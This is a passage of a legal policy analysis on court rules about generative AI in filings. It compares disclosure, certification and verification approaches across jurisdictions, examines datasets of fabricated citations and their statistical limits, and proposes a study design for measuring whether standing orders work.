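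That prediction matters because the critics see real benefits in AI, especially for people who cannot afford a lawyer. In the same article, Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school objected that outright bans take a valuable resource from litigants who can neither pay for a lawyer nor qualify for legal aid. He thought judges could check those litigants' citations with the research tools courts already have. Chief Justice Bell would answer that he wants to spare his judges that burden. Neither Linna nor the 2023 article gives figures on how many people gave up AI because of an order, so the chilling effect remains plausible but unmeasured.

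The objection to inconsistent orders has grown stronger. By February 2024, Law360 had counted 23 standing orders on AI, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges, and some districts already had two or three different ones. By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders, rules or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). In the federal court in Chicago, Judge Coleman has a ban, while a colleague's short order, which cites Grossman, Grimm and Brown, only tells people using AI to obey the existing rules (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

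The three authors wanted rules of procedure to be technology-neutral, because search engines and word processors would soon contain language models and no one could predict what legal software would look like in two years. They were right about the software, but they also assumed that established legal databases carried no risk of fake citations. That assumption was safer when the databases mostly returned lists of real cases than it is now that they also write answers. The mistake, if anything, supports their argument against rules that name specific tools.

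A rule about the accuracy of citations is also easier to enforce than a rule about AI use. An opponent can show that a case does not exist by searching for it. To show that someone used AI, a court needs an admission, records or detection software, and Grossman, Grimm and Brown had little confidence in the software. In one experiment they describe, a detector wrongly labeled the work of non-native English speakers as AI-generated because the students used a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. A court that relied on such a detector could accuse an honest litigant of making a false declaration.

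Their central claim, however, is that the orders are redundant. Besides Rule 11, they point to lawyers' professional duties of competence, candour and confidentiality, and to Rule 26(g), which requires a similar inquiry in discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). If the threat of sanctions under these rules does not deter someone, they found it "hard to imagine" what one judge's standing order would add.

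The article overstates the reach of the existing rules. It treats citing a non-existent case as a breach of the candour rule even if AI supplied the case, but a lawyer fooled by a chatbot has not knowingly said anything false. The duty of competence fits that mistake better. Existing duties therefore forbid almost everything the standing orders were aimed at, but courts can't always punish it because of gaps such as Rule 11's bad-faith requirement in some circuits.

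A rule can also work by informing people rather than threatening them. Judge Kang told Law360 that lawyers kept pleading ignorance of AI's mistakes to avoid sanctions, and that he saw his order partly as a way to educate them. The 2023 critics see no harm in a standing order that warns litigants about AI, and such a warning requires no declaration from anyone. They also recommend notices on court websites for people without lawyers.

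The authors would prefer any binding rule to cover a whole court and to follow public consultation. Surprisingly, they accept that courts may require self-represented litigants to disclose AI help with drafting, which they compare to existing requirements in some places to reveal that a lawyer has ghostwritten a document. But this leaves a disclosure rule in place for a group whose access to justice they want to protect. Self-represented litigants are the people most likely to misunderstand such a rule and the least able to replace the tool if the rule scares them off it. The best justification, which the authors do not give, may be that no licensing body can discipline these litigants, so the court has fewer ways to hold them to account.

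### Why Judge Fuentes withdrew his order

Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, was among the first federal judges to require disclosure of AI use. His 2023 order made parties who used generative AI for research or drafting name the tool and explain how they had used it. On 9 January 2024 he narrowed the order so that parties had to disclose only that they had used AI. Fuentes (2024) explained in *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes* that he had never meant to compel disclosure of protected work product.

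He accepted only part of the critique. He called the commentators' concerns about definitions "overblown" and still declined to define generative AI, because no party had felt obliged to disclose internet searches, spelling checks or ordinary Westlaw research. This is useful evidence that lawyers can apply a vague rule sensibly, but it comes from one courtroom, and a judge does not see which lawyers avoided AI altogether to be safe.

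The revised order also shows a difficulty with disclosure in general. Fuentes wanted the information to help him confirm the accuracy of the parties' research, but he assured them that it would not trigger "greater judicial scrutiny" of their briefs. Disclosure helps a judge find fabricated citations only if the judge gives closer scrutiny to briefs that disclose AI use, and that scrutiny gives honest lawyers a reason to hide their use of AI.

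Fuentes withdrew his disclosure order almost a year after first issuing it. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that he told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that the order was slightly burdensome and no longer necessary. Supporters of permissive rules can fairly cite his opinion, since he had tried requiring disclosure. But his reported reasons don't show whether the order had any effect on fabricated citations.

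### Relying on existing duties

The lightest permissive approach adds no new duties. The Illinois Supreme Court (2024) policy, announced on 18 December 2024, allows lawyers and litigants to use AI if they meet existing legal and ethical standards, and does not require them to disclose it in their pleadings. The policy covers only state courts, so a Chicago lawyer may draft with AI for a state judge and still face Judge Coleman's prohibition in federal court.

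The federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia has also issued no AI standing orders. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema told a bar association lunch in June 2026 that the court's Alexandria division had no plans to issue any. She also warned that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. She was describing one division's plans, not a formal decision by the district, but her remarks show that a busy federal court can still prefer to deal with fabricated citations case by case after three years of them.

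The Fifth Circuit made its choice more deliberately. A subcommittee of three judges drafted the AI certificate, and the court considered thirteen comments from judges, professors and practitioners before dropping it. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court instead reminded everyone to check filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence. The reminder cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the appellate rules, which deals with bankruptcy appeals, but the judges apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B). People made errors like this long before chatbots, and a duty of accuracy covers them too.

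The same court later applied its approach to Heather Hersh, a lawyer who had signed a reply brief appealing sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims. The judges found that her brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Hersh first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) found this not credible in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* and ordered her to pay $2,500.

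Hersh's case supports the claim that a court can punish both a false citation and an evasive explanation without any AI rule. The abandoned certificate might still have made the court's work easier. Whichever version Hersh had signed would have been false, and the court could have relied on that without searching four free databases for the "paraphrased summaries" she blamed. It is less clear that signing would have made her check the quotations, since she had already signed a brief that the existing rules required her to check.

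England has also relied on professional duties. In June 2025 Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior High Court judge, gave the leading judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which dealt with two sets of false citations. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against the council. In the other, a solicitor whose client was suing a Qatari bank had relied on the client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

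The barrister denied using AI. The court could find that she had failed in her duties without deciding whether she had used it, because the cases were false either way. Writers who favor permissive rules claim this as a practical advantage of their approach. But Sharp also concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and she called on the heads of barristers' chambers and the managers of law firms to ensure that lawyers followed it. A court can therefore reject the need for a special rule about AI and still think that the existing duties are failing in practice.

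### Guidance on using AI

The Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, published guidelines for litigants in May 2024 and a practice note, SC Gen 25, in 2026. In the guidelines, the court asks people to understand the limits of the tools they use and to protect confidential information. It also says that parties should ordinarily tell each other about AI assistance, and it encourages self-represented litigants to name the tool in the document. This approach is permissive because litigants can choose their tools, but it shares with restrictive rules an expectation of disclosure, though with no fixed penalty.

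The Victorian Law Reform Commission examined the subject at the state government's request, receiving 29 submissions and holding 49 consultations, including a workshop with 15 community legal centres. Its report, which became public in February 2026, treats checking as more important than disclosure. That priority makes sense because a judge who learns that AI helped to write a brief still does not know whether the cases are real. Confirmation that someone has opened and read each case gives the judge useful information about every citation, provided that the person is telling the truth.

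Guidance is easy to update and unlikely to get anyone penalized on a technicality, but it depends on people reading it. A barrister in Melbourne will probably hear about new guidelines from colleagues or a professional body, but a tenant preparing a first appeal may never see them. Courts can reduce this problem by putting the warning on the form the tenant has to file.

### Requiring verification whatever the tool

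A tool-neutral verification duty applies to the filing itself. In Queensland, the Supreme Court's Practice Direction 5 of 2025 requires written submissions to name a person responsible for their references. The court does not have to ask what software that person used. Naming someone also deals with a problem from *Mata*, where one lawyer did the research and another signed the filing without looking anything up.

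Florida has gone furthest. Several of the state's trial circuits had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced those orders with one sentence in the statewide rule on signatures. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard, a judge may sanction a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

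The wording is stricter than it first appears. The same rule has long made signers represent that there are good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new sentence has no such qualification. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case therefore makes a false representation even if they honestly believed the case was real or checked it with a tool that failed. That may be harsh on a self-represented litigant who did their best, although the judge can take that into account when choosing a sanction.

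The rule is less demanding than it could be in another respect. It does not say how to check citations, and "accurately cited" can be read in more than one way. Citing a non-existent case plainly breaches the rule, and inventing a quotation from a real case very probably does too. But a lawyer who gives the right name, volume and page for a case that does not support the argument could claim to have cited it accurately, even though the judge has been misled. SC Gen 23 leaves less room for that excuse because it also makes filers verify relevance. Elrod observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, so courts copying Florida would do well to add that an authority must support the point the filer cites it for.

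In a companion order, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. They may still educate people about AI and warn them about sanctions. Muñiz called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork they had created. He did not suggest that they had failed to reduce fabricated citations. The court also did not follow the procedure that Grossman, Grimm and Brown recommended. It amended the rule without prior consultation and accepted comments until 11 August, eight weeks after the change took effect.

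Demir lists the similar rules in Texas and California only as proposals.

The permissive approaches ask different things of a person with a finished brief:

| Court or rule | What the filer must do | Must the filer mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois state courts | Meet existing legal and ethical duties | No |
| Alexandria division, Virginia | Make the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires | Only if a judge orders it in that case |
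| Fifth Circuit | Check the filing for truthfulness and accuracy | No |
| England after *Ayinde* | Check AI research against authoritative sources | No |
| Victoria's 2024 guidelines | Understand the tool's limits and avoid misleading anyone | Ordinarily, to the other parties |
| Queensland Practice Direction 5 | Name a person who answers for the references | No |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Represent by signing that authorities exist and are accurately cited | No, and lower courts may not require it |

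Someone without a lawyer can fairly easily check whether an American case exists, because Google Scholar and CourtListener offer free searches. Confirming that the case supports the argument takes more time and some legal understanding. A permissive rule lets that person use AI, but it also holds them responsible for mistakes they may be poorly equipped to find.

### If existing duties were enough

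Judges who favour restriction can reply that the permissive approach has already been tried. Rule 11 and lawyers' professional duties applied before *Mata* and still apply, yet recorded cases have multiplied. In early 2024 Grossman expected fake citations to go away as lawyers learned what AI could not do, but they did not. The Fifth Circuit decided in June 2024 that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. Within two years Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", despite the news stories, training sessions and judicial warnings. By then one database held 239 cases involving American lawyers alone.

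This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks courts need only repeat the existing rules. The usual answer is that fabricated citations also multiplied under restrictive rules. Lawyers kept citing false cases as the number of American judges with some kind of AI order or guidance grew from a few dozen to hundreds. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania adding certification requirements in 2025, two years after the first ones. Bell said that some of his concerns had increased seven months into his own practice note. Elrod lists eleven cases in which lawyers within her circuit filed documents containing AI errors. One is from the Northern District of Texas, where Starr adopted his certificate, though the list does not show whether his certificate or any other AI rule applied to that brief.

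The answer rebuts a simple argument from growth, because if rising numbers of fabricated citations prove that existing duties have failed, they prove the same about disclosure and certification rules. But it doesn't show that restrictive rules are useless. Courts often adopt such rules because they have seen fabricated citations, so the rules would tend to appear where the problem is worst even if they helped. The "hundreds" of American orders also include mere reminders and cover only some of the country's judges. Very few courts have tried a full ban, so growth under disclosure rules is weak evidence about bans.

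A rising total also does not show that filers have become less careful under either kind of rule. Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 5%, or 50, contain a fabricated citation. Two years later they file 20,000, but better tools and more careful checking have cut the rate to 1%. The court now has 200 bad briefs, four times as many, even though the risk in each AI-assisted brief has fallen by four-fifths. Both sides can use those numbers to support their case, and choosing between them requires the number of AI-assisted briefs filed, which the public record does not include.

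The growth counts more against relying only on existing duties than against other permissive designs, because careless filers have ignored those duties since 2023, whereas Florida's express representation is too new to have a record. Florida could also provide a better test than the national totals. On one day in June 2026, all of its circuits gained the same new rule, while some lost their disclosure orders and others had none. If disclosure had been preventing fabricated citations, they should increase more, or fall less, in the circuits that lost the orders than in the others. To find out, researchers would have to check the citations in a sample of filings from before and after the change.

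## Whether courts with stricter rules record fewer fabricated citations

Until Florida's rule change produces results, anyone comparing courts has to use lists of cases in which a judge noticed something wrong. Two of these lists are large and have published inclusion rules, but neither shows that stricter courts record fewer fabricated citations.

### The two main datasets

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the larger of the two and covers courts worldwide. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the list in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The list had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and found that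 1,492 of the 2,184 entries (68%) were American.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls "a judgment call". One of the earliest entries, from Manchester, is based on a report in the *Law Society Gazette* and may have no formal decision behind it. In another, an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer after he filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT, which is not a citation. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained anything false. Charlotin's checking software then found at least two hallucinations in it.

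The list therefore covers more than fabricated citations. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October 2026, or 42%, involved misrepresented authority. Many of those filings also contained fabrications, but comparing courts by their totals would mix the two problems.

The second dataset comes from *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), by the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. It covers 520 cases from ten countries and territories, decided between January 2023 and September 2025. A case counts if the official record notes that someone used AI, or probably did, to prepare material for the proceedings. The dataset excludes cases known only from news reports or commentary.

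UNSW's definition is broader than Charlotin's because it doesn't require an error. It covers cases where judges mention using AI to prepare their reasons, as well as *Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, in which a man brought a hopeless claim against his former employer on ChatGPT's advice. The published summary of that case mentions no fabricated citations. The researchers call their dataset "the tip of the iceberg", partly because parties can correct an error before the hearing, leaving no trace of it in the judgment.

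### Late entries and the apparent decline

Researchers often find a decision months after the court issued it. Charlotin's list held 712 decisions in late December 2025. By October 2026 it held 2,203, of which Demir counts 1,264 from 2026. The other 939 were from before 2026, so more than 200 older decisions had been added since December.

These delays matter because the list now seems to show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. He may be right, but the most recent quarters are also the least complete.

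On 17 May 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,455 cases. According to the November figures, courts had by that date issued about 1,631 of the decisions now listed. Of these, 944 were from before 2026, 462 were from the first quarter, and about 225 were from the first 47 days of the second quarter, assuming that quarter's decisions were spread evenly. The May list was therefore missing about 176 decisions.

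If 176 cases were also missing in November, all from July onward, the corrected rate since July would be about 4.6 cases a day rather than 3.4. The rate was 5.1 in the first quarter and 4.8 in the second. Late entries could therefore account for most of the decline, although Charlotin may now be finding cases faster than he did in the spring.

Even a real decline in fabricated citations would not show which rules had worked. American judges kept issuing orders on AI use while the models improved, and the national total combines courts that have such orders with courts that don't.

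### New South Wales and Victoria

Australia seems to offer a cleaner comparison because its two largest states have similar legal systems but chose opposite approaches to AI. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession classifies the rules of the New South Wales courts it lists as "restricted" and those of the Victorian courts as "permitted". Of the 87 Australian cases, 26 are from one of these states and 21 are from the other.

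Dividing by population gives a rough rate. New South Wales has about 8.6 million people and Victoria about 7.1 million. The comparison also has to allow for chance, since two identical states would rarely record exactly the same number of cases. If cases occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 26 is then consistent with a true average between about 17 and 38, and a count of 21 with one between about 13 and 32 (95% confidence intervals).

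The conclusion is the same whichever state has the larger count, and the table shows both cases. The last column is the New South Wales rate divided by the Victorian rate, so a number below 1 means that New South Wales, the stricter state, has the lower rate.

| Larger count in | New South Wales, cases per million (95% interval) | Victoria, cases per million (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
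|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 3.0 (2.0–4.4) | 3.0 (1.8–4.5) | 1.02 (0.58–1.82) |
| Victoria | 2.4 (1.5–3.7) | 3.7 (2.4–5.4) | 0.67 (0.38–1.19) |

In the first row, the rates are nearly identical. In the second, the rate in New South Wales is a third lower than in Victoria, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If Victoria has 21 cases, the difference would be statistically significant only if New South Wales had 12 or fewer, which would put its rate at less than half of Victoria's. The effect of a rule that prevented a quarter of all fabricated citations would therefore not be detectable in these numbers.

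Queensland, which the researchers also classify as permissive, has 14 cases among about 5.7 million people, or 2.5 per million (interval 1.3 to 4.1). Adding this third state doesn't reveal any pattern.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the cases are not fully independent. One self-represented litigant, Ms Luck, apparently used AI in several Federal Court cases before the court declared her a vexatious litigant. A few litigants with several cases each can noticeably change a count of 21 or 26.

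### Why the comparison would fail with more data

More cases would narrow the intervals but leave several larger problems. The first is that the counts include courts the states don't control. UNSW sorted cases by the location of the hearing or court registry, so a federal case heard in Sydney can count toward New South Wales even though Bell's practice note does not bind federal judges. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, for example, a solicitor used ChatGPT in a case before a federal court in New South Wales. Victoria's total has the same problem. In *Dayal*, a solicitor gave a federal court there a list of fictitious authorities from an AI tool in the legal software LEAP.

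Seven of the 14 Australian cases that the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession summarises in detail come from federal courts or the federal Fair Work Commission. The researchers chose these cases partly because other judgments often cite them, so the federal share of the whole dataset may differ. If that share were also half, only about 13 and 10 state court cases would be left to compare.

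Timing is another difficulty. The dataset covers 33 months, but SC Gen 23 applied only in the last eight. Three-quarters of the Australian decisions date from 2025, which helps, but a decision can concern documents filed months earlier. The judgment in *Valu* came out on 31 January 2025, three days before the practice note took effect. Had it come out a week later, the case would have looked like a failure of a rule that did not exist when the solicitor filed his submissions. The researchers tried to record when people had used AI but often could not tell from the judgments.

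Courts also differ in what they publish. Many Australian courts release only selected decisions, usually those made by higher courts or that have some legal significance. The public often cannot see the documents that parties file. In October 2025, the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced that it had referred a lawyer to the regulator for citing fake cases, but the case had not appeared in the official records when the UNSW researchers finished their report. If one state's courts publish more of their routine judgments, that state will seem to have more fabricated citations.

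The most serious problem is that a rule can change how many cases a court records. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession warns that judges may be more likely to discuss AI explicitly once formal guidance exists. *Bottrill v Graham (No 2)*, a June 2025 decision of the District Court of New South Wales, shows how this could happen. A self-represented defendant admitted using AI for submissions that cited imaginary cases. Judge Judith Gibson noted that the citations were false and that the defendant had not included the verification that the practice note requires in the body of the document. Without that requirement, the judge would have had one less reason to mention AI.

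Suppose that people in each of two states file 100 documents containing fabricated citations, and judges record 20% of them. One state then adopts a strict rule that cuts the number of such documents to 75 but makes judges more alert, so they record 32%. That state's recorded total rises from 20 to 24, while the other's stays at 20. The strict rule looks harmful in the records even though it prevented a quarter of these filings. Conversely, a rule that discouraged parties from reporting each other could lower the recorded total even if fabricated citations became more common.

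Comparing individual courts would remove the federal cases, but it would leave very few cases per court. UNSW's 87 Australian cases come from 23 courts, tribunals and commissions, an average of fewer than four each.

### May v Costaras and DPP v GR

Two judgments from August 2025 show what these counts leave out. In *May v Costaras*, decided six months after SC Gen 23 took effect, a self-represented woman openly told the New South Wales Court of Appeal that she had used AI for her written submissions and the slides for her oral argument. She cited many authorities, but most were barely relevant and at least one did not exist.

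Six days later, the Supreme Court of Victoria gave judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, the case in which the prosecution signed joint submissions without checking the defence lawyers' AI-generated authorities. According to the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's summary, the revised submissions also contained errors. Victoria's guidelines had been in place for fifteen months, and Justice James Elliott cited them when he told the lawyers they must independently and thoroughly verify anything AI produces.

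Both courts expected anyone who used AI for legal argument to check the result. New South Wales also required the person to record that check in the document. Neither approach prevented a false citation from reaching the judges, but one failure under each rule is no measure of how often either succeeds.

The two cases are also hard to compare because a lawyer who fails to check has the training and databases to do it, whereas Bell, who sat in *May*, thought the respondent could not check the accuracy or relevance of what AI had given her. He and his colleagues stressed that she had been doing her best, and Justice Anthony Payne suggested that courts might need "more intrusive case management techniques" for such litigants. The dataset counts her case and the lawyers' case as one each.

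Disclosing AI use did not ensure accuracy either. In *Wang v Moutidis*, a self-represented defendant in Victoria told the court that AI had written his closing submissions. The submissions contained non-existent cases and invented quotations from expert reports. The judge set them aside and relied on what the defendant had said at the trial.

### Comparing countries

The same method gives a rate for each country in the UNSW dataset, using rounded populations. Ireland and South Africa have three cases each and Hong Kong has one, so the table leaves them out.

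| Country | Cases to September 2025 | Cases per million people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 87 | 3.1 | 2.5–3.9 |
| New Zealand | 10 | 1.9 | 0.9–3.5 |
| Canada | 57 | 1.4 | 1.0–1.8 |
| United States | 319 | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.17 | 0.004–0.93 |
| India | 8 | 0.005 | 0.002–0.011 |

These figures could support the case for permissive rules. Singapore's courts issued a circular in 2024 that allows AI and holds the user responsible for the content, and the country has one recorded case. The United Kingdom relies mostly on existing duties and has half the American rate. Australia has one of the strictest major courts and the highest rate.

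The table's rates are not a reliable measure of how often people in each country file AI-tainted documents. Australia's rate, relative to population, is more than 500 times India's. It is far more likely that a team in Sydney found Australian cases more easily than that Australians file such documents 500 times as often. The researchers say they could search only records accessible from Australia.

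Even without that problem, Singapore is too small for its one case to show that its rule works. A count of one is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.93 per million, and the top of that range is about the American rate.

Population is also a crude measure of how much litigation a country has. According to figures the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession cites, American state courts alone receive about 66 million cases a year, while Australian courts finalised 1.2 million in 2023–24. Australia's rate is three times the American rate when measured by population, but fifteen times when measured by these caseloads. The two caseload figures don't cover the same kinds of cases, and the Australian one leaves out the tribunals where many self-represented litigants appear. But the table cannot support a conclusion about rules when the choice of denominator can change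 the result by a factor of five.

American records are easier to search. PACER, the online system for US federal courts, lets anyone pay to read the documents parties have filed, so a researcher can find errors that no judgment mentions. This should raise the American numbers, but Australia's are still higher in UNSW's data.

Models may also make more mistakes about the law of smaller countries. *Place Matters*, a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues summarised by LLRX, tested AI tools on the same legal scenarios set in different locations. Hallucinations appeared in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. If so, equally careful lawyers would file more false citations in Sydney than in Los Angeles, even if their courts had the same rules. The difference is much too small to explain the whole gap, and those rates are probably out of date.

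Three British counts show how much the number of cases found depends on who is searching. UNSW found 31 cases up to September 2025. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries thirteen months later. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, had known of only two or three British cases in February 2025. His tracker includes suspected and disputed errors, and one judgment may produce more than one entry. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

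The Bureau counted problems with AI tools of any kind. One of its cases, unrelated to legal citations, concerns a police officer who asked Microsoft Copilot for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. Using Lee's total instead of UNSW's would triple the British rate in the table and put it slightly above Canada's. Part of that increase comes from an extra year of cases and part from looser inclusion rules, but the totals alone aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

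Few of these countries are clearly restrictive or permissive, and a national rate for Australia or the United States averages over courts with opposite rules.

### American courts and the missing study

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of US standing orders on fabricated citations, even though the United States has the most rules and the most recorded cases and so ought to provide the best evidence.

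The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) nonetheless says that "disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working". Its evidence is that courts and opponents had caught over 1,500 hallucinations across the United States in three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. The 1,500 figure looks like a misreading, because Charlotin's whole worldwide list had 1,455 cases nineteen days earlier, and Vaquill counted only 1,492 American ones in October. An earlier National Law Review article similarly notes that more than 300 standing orders failed to stop the rise. It attributes all 716 cases then on record to lawyers, although Charlotin's list includes self-represented litigants.

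Even with correct numbers, the argument would fail because neither article compares courts with disclosure rules to courts without them. The June article makes a better argument: a court can discover a breach of a disclosure rule only after the document is filed. This is true, but a rule can also work by making someone check before filing.

Individual failures are just as inconclusive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a lawyer in the Southern District of Texas whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. The district has a standing order warning people to check AI output. This case shows that a warning does not stop everyone, but it can't tell us how often warnings work.

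Charlotin's list makes it easy to count cases by district, but two weeks of entries are too few to show whether a district's rules work. Fifty consecutive entries dated between 9 and 23 January 2026 include 31 decisions from federal trial courts. None came from Nebraska or Hawaii, which both have district-wide disclosure rules. But 31 decisions across 94 federal districts is an average of about one for every three districts, so two average districts would have about an even chance of recording none even if their rules had no effect. Nebraska and Hawaii also have fewer cases than most districts, which makes a count of zero more likely. The Eastern District of California had three decisions among these entries, but two were immigration cases with very similar names, which may point to one careless lawyer rather than a wider problem in the district.

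Longer periods would produce larger numbers, but judges who have written an AI order may look harder than their colleagues for fabricated citations.

### A test that could work

A proper study would take a random sample of briefs from one federal district, look up every citation, and measure the share of briefs with at least one fabricated citation. The result would not depend on judges noticing fabrications, and the sample would include briefs without fabrications, which Charlotin's list leaves out. American federal courts are well suited to such a study because their briefs are available through PACER.

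The next step is to find similar cases under different rules. Many federal districts assign civil cases to judges largely at random, so lawyers usually cannot choose a judge with a convenient AI policy. Rules vary widely within the Northern District of Illinois, from Coleman's ban on AI drafting to Judge Iain Johnston's order, which, according to Ballard Spahr (2024), simply reminds people of their existing duties. Johnston, however, sits in the Rockford division, which has separate cases from Chicago's. Researchers would have to compare judges within one division and exclude cases assigned to a particular judge for a special reason, such as a connection to an earlier lawsuit.

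Researchers would also need to know exactly when each order began. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a tracker that lists AI orders by court, with their dates, the kinds of AI they cover and whether they require disclosure or verification. This is close to what the study needs, but researchers would have to check it against the judges' own web pages for orders that changed or disappeared, as Fuentes's did.

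With those dates, the researchers could compare briefs from before and after each order. Suppose 3% of briefs initially contained a fabricated citation, both for judges who later issued orders and for judges who never did. A year later, the figure is 2% for the first group and 2.6% for the second. Better models and greater awareness presumably explain the fall of 0.4 percentage points among judges without orders. The figure fell by a full point among judges with orders, so the estimated effect of the orders is the difference, 0.6 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

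If the two groups of judges had very different rates of fabricated citations even before the orders, case assignment was probably not as random as it seemed. A judge may also issue an order just after an unusually bad run of briefs, and the following months would then look better even if the order did nothing. Researchers could reduce that risk by comparing those months with several years before the order instead of just the last few months.

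Some details would affect the result:

- The sample should exclude complaints, because a plaintiff normally writes the complaint before learning who the judge will be. The National Law Review article raises this uncertainty as an objection to the orders.
- Every brief should count under the order that applied to it, even if the lawyer ignored the order. Excluding people who disobeyed would measure the effect of obedience, not the effect of the rule.
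- Whoever checks the citations should not know which judge had the case, since deciding whether a citation is invented or just badly mistyped takes some judgment.
- The results should separate fabricated citations from misrepresented authority, since a rule might reduce one and leave the other unchanged.

The study would need many briefs. If 2% contain a fabricated citation and an order cuts this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, they would need nearly 11,000. A comparison before and after the orders involves four groups instead of two and needs about twice as many briefs in each. Briefs before the same judge also tend to resemble one another, so the study would need even more. Checking that many citations by hand would once have been impractical, but software can now check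 them first and people can examine the doubtful ones.

Even this design could miss an order's effect, because the same lawyers appear before judges with and without orders, and a firm may adopt the strictest judge's requirements for all its work. Fabricated citations would then fall equally in both groups, and the study would find no effect even though the order had reduced them. Comparing the district with similar districts that have no orders could reveal this spillover, but that comparison would lack random assignment. Researchers could also look separately at self-represented litigants, who usually have only one case and so are less likely to carry habits from one judge to another.

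Law360 counted 23 orders in early 2024, which were too few for such a study, but there are now enough to test disclosure and certification requirements. Full bans will be harder to test, because Law360 reports that only a few federal judges ever prohibited AI drafting and that the 2025 orders mostly resembled the earlier, milder ones. With so few judges, researchers could not easily separate the effect of a ban from the effects of other differences between judges.

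## Whether the rules reach the people who file fabricated citations

Most of the people caught filing AI-fabricated material are not lawyers. Of the 87 Australian cases collected by UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 68 involve self-represented litigants, 10 involve legal professionals, and 9 involve others, such as expert witnesses and lay advocates. Self-represented litigants are also the largest group in the other big collections, though the lawyers' share varies a good deal.

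| Collection | Self-represented | Lawyers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, to September 2025 (UNSW) | 68 (78%) | 10 (11%) | 9 (10%) |
| All ten countries and territories, to September 2025 (UNSW) | 351 (68%) | 139 (27%) | 30 (6%) |
| United States, October 2026 (Charlotin's list, counted by Vaquill) | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) | About 20 (1%) |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 (Lee) | 64% | 18% | 18% |

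People without lawyers may use AI more, so these shares don't show that they are more careless than lawyers. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Bay Area counties, excluding debt collection cases. The Australian figures may also understate the lawyers' share, since courts sometimes refer a lawyer to the regulator with little mention of it in the published record.

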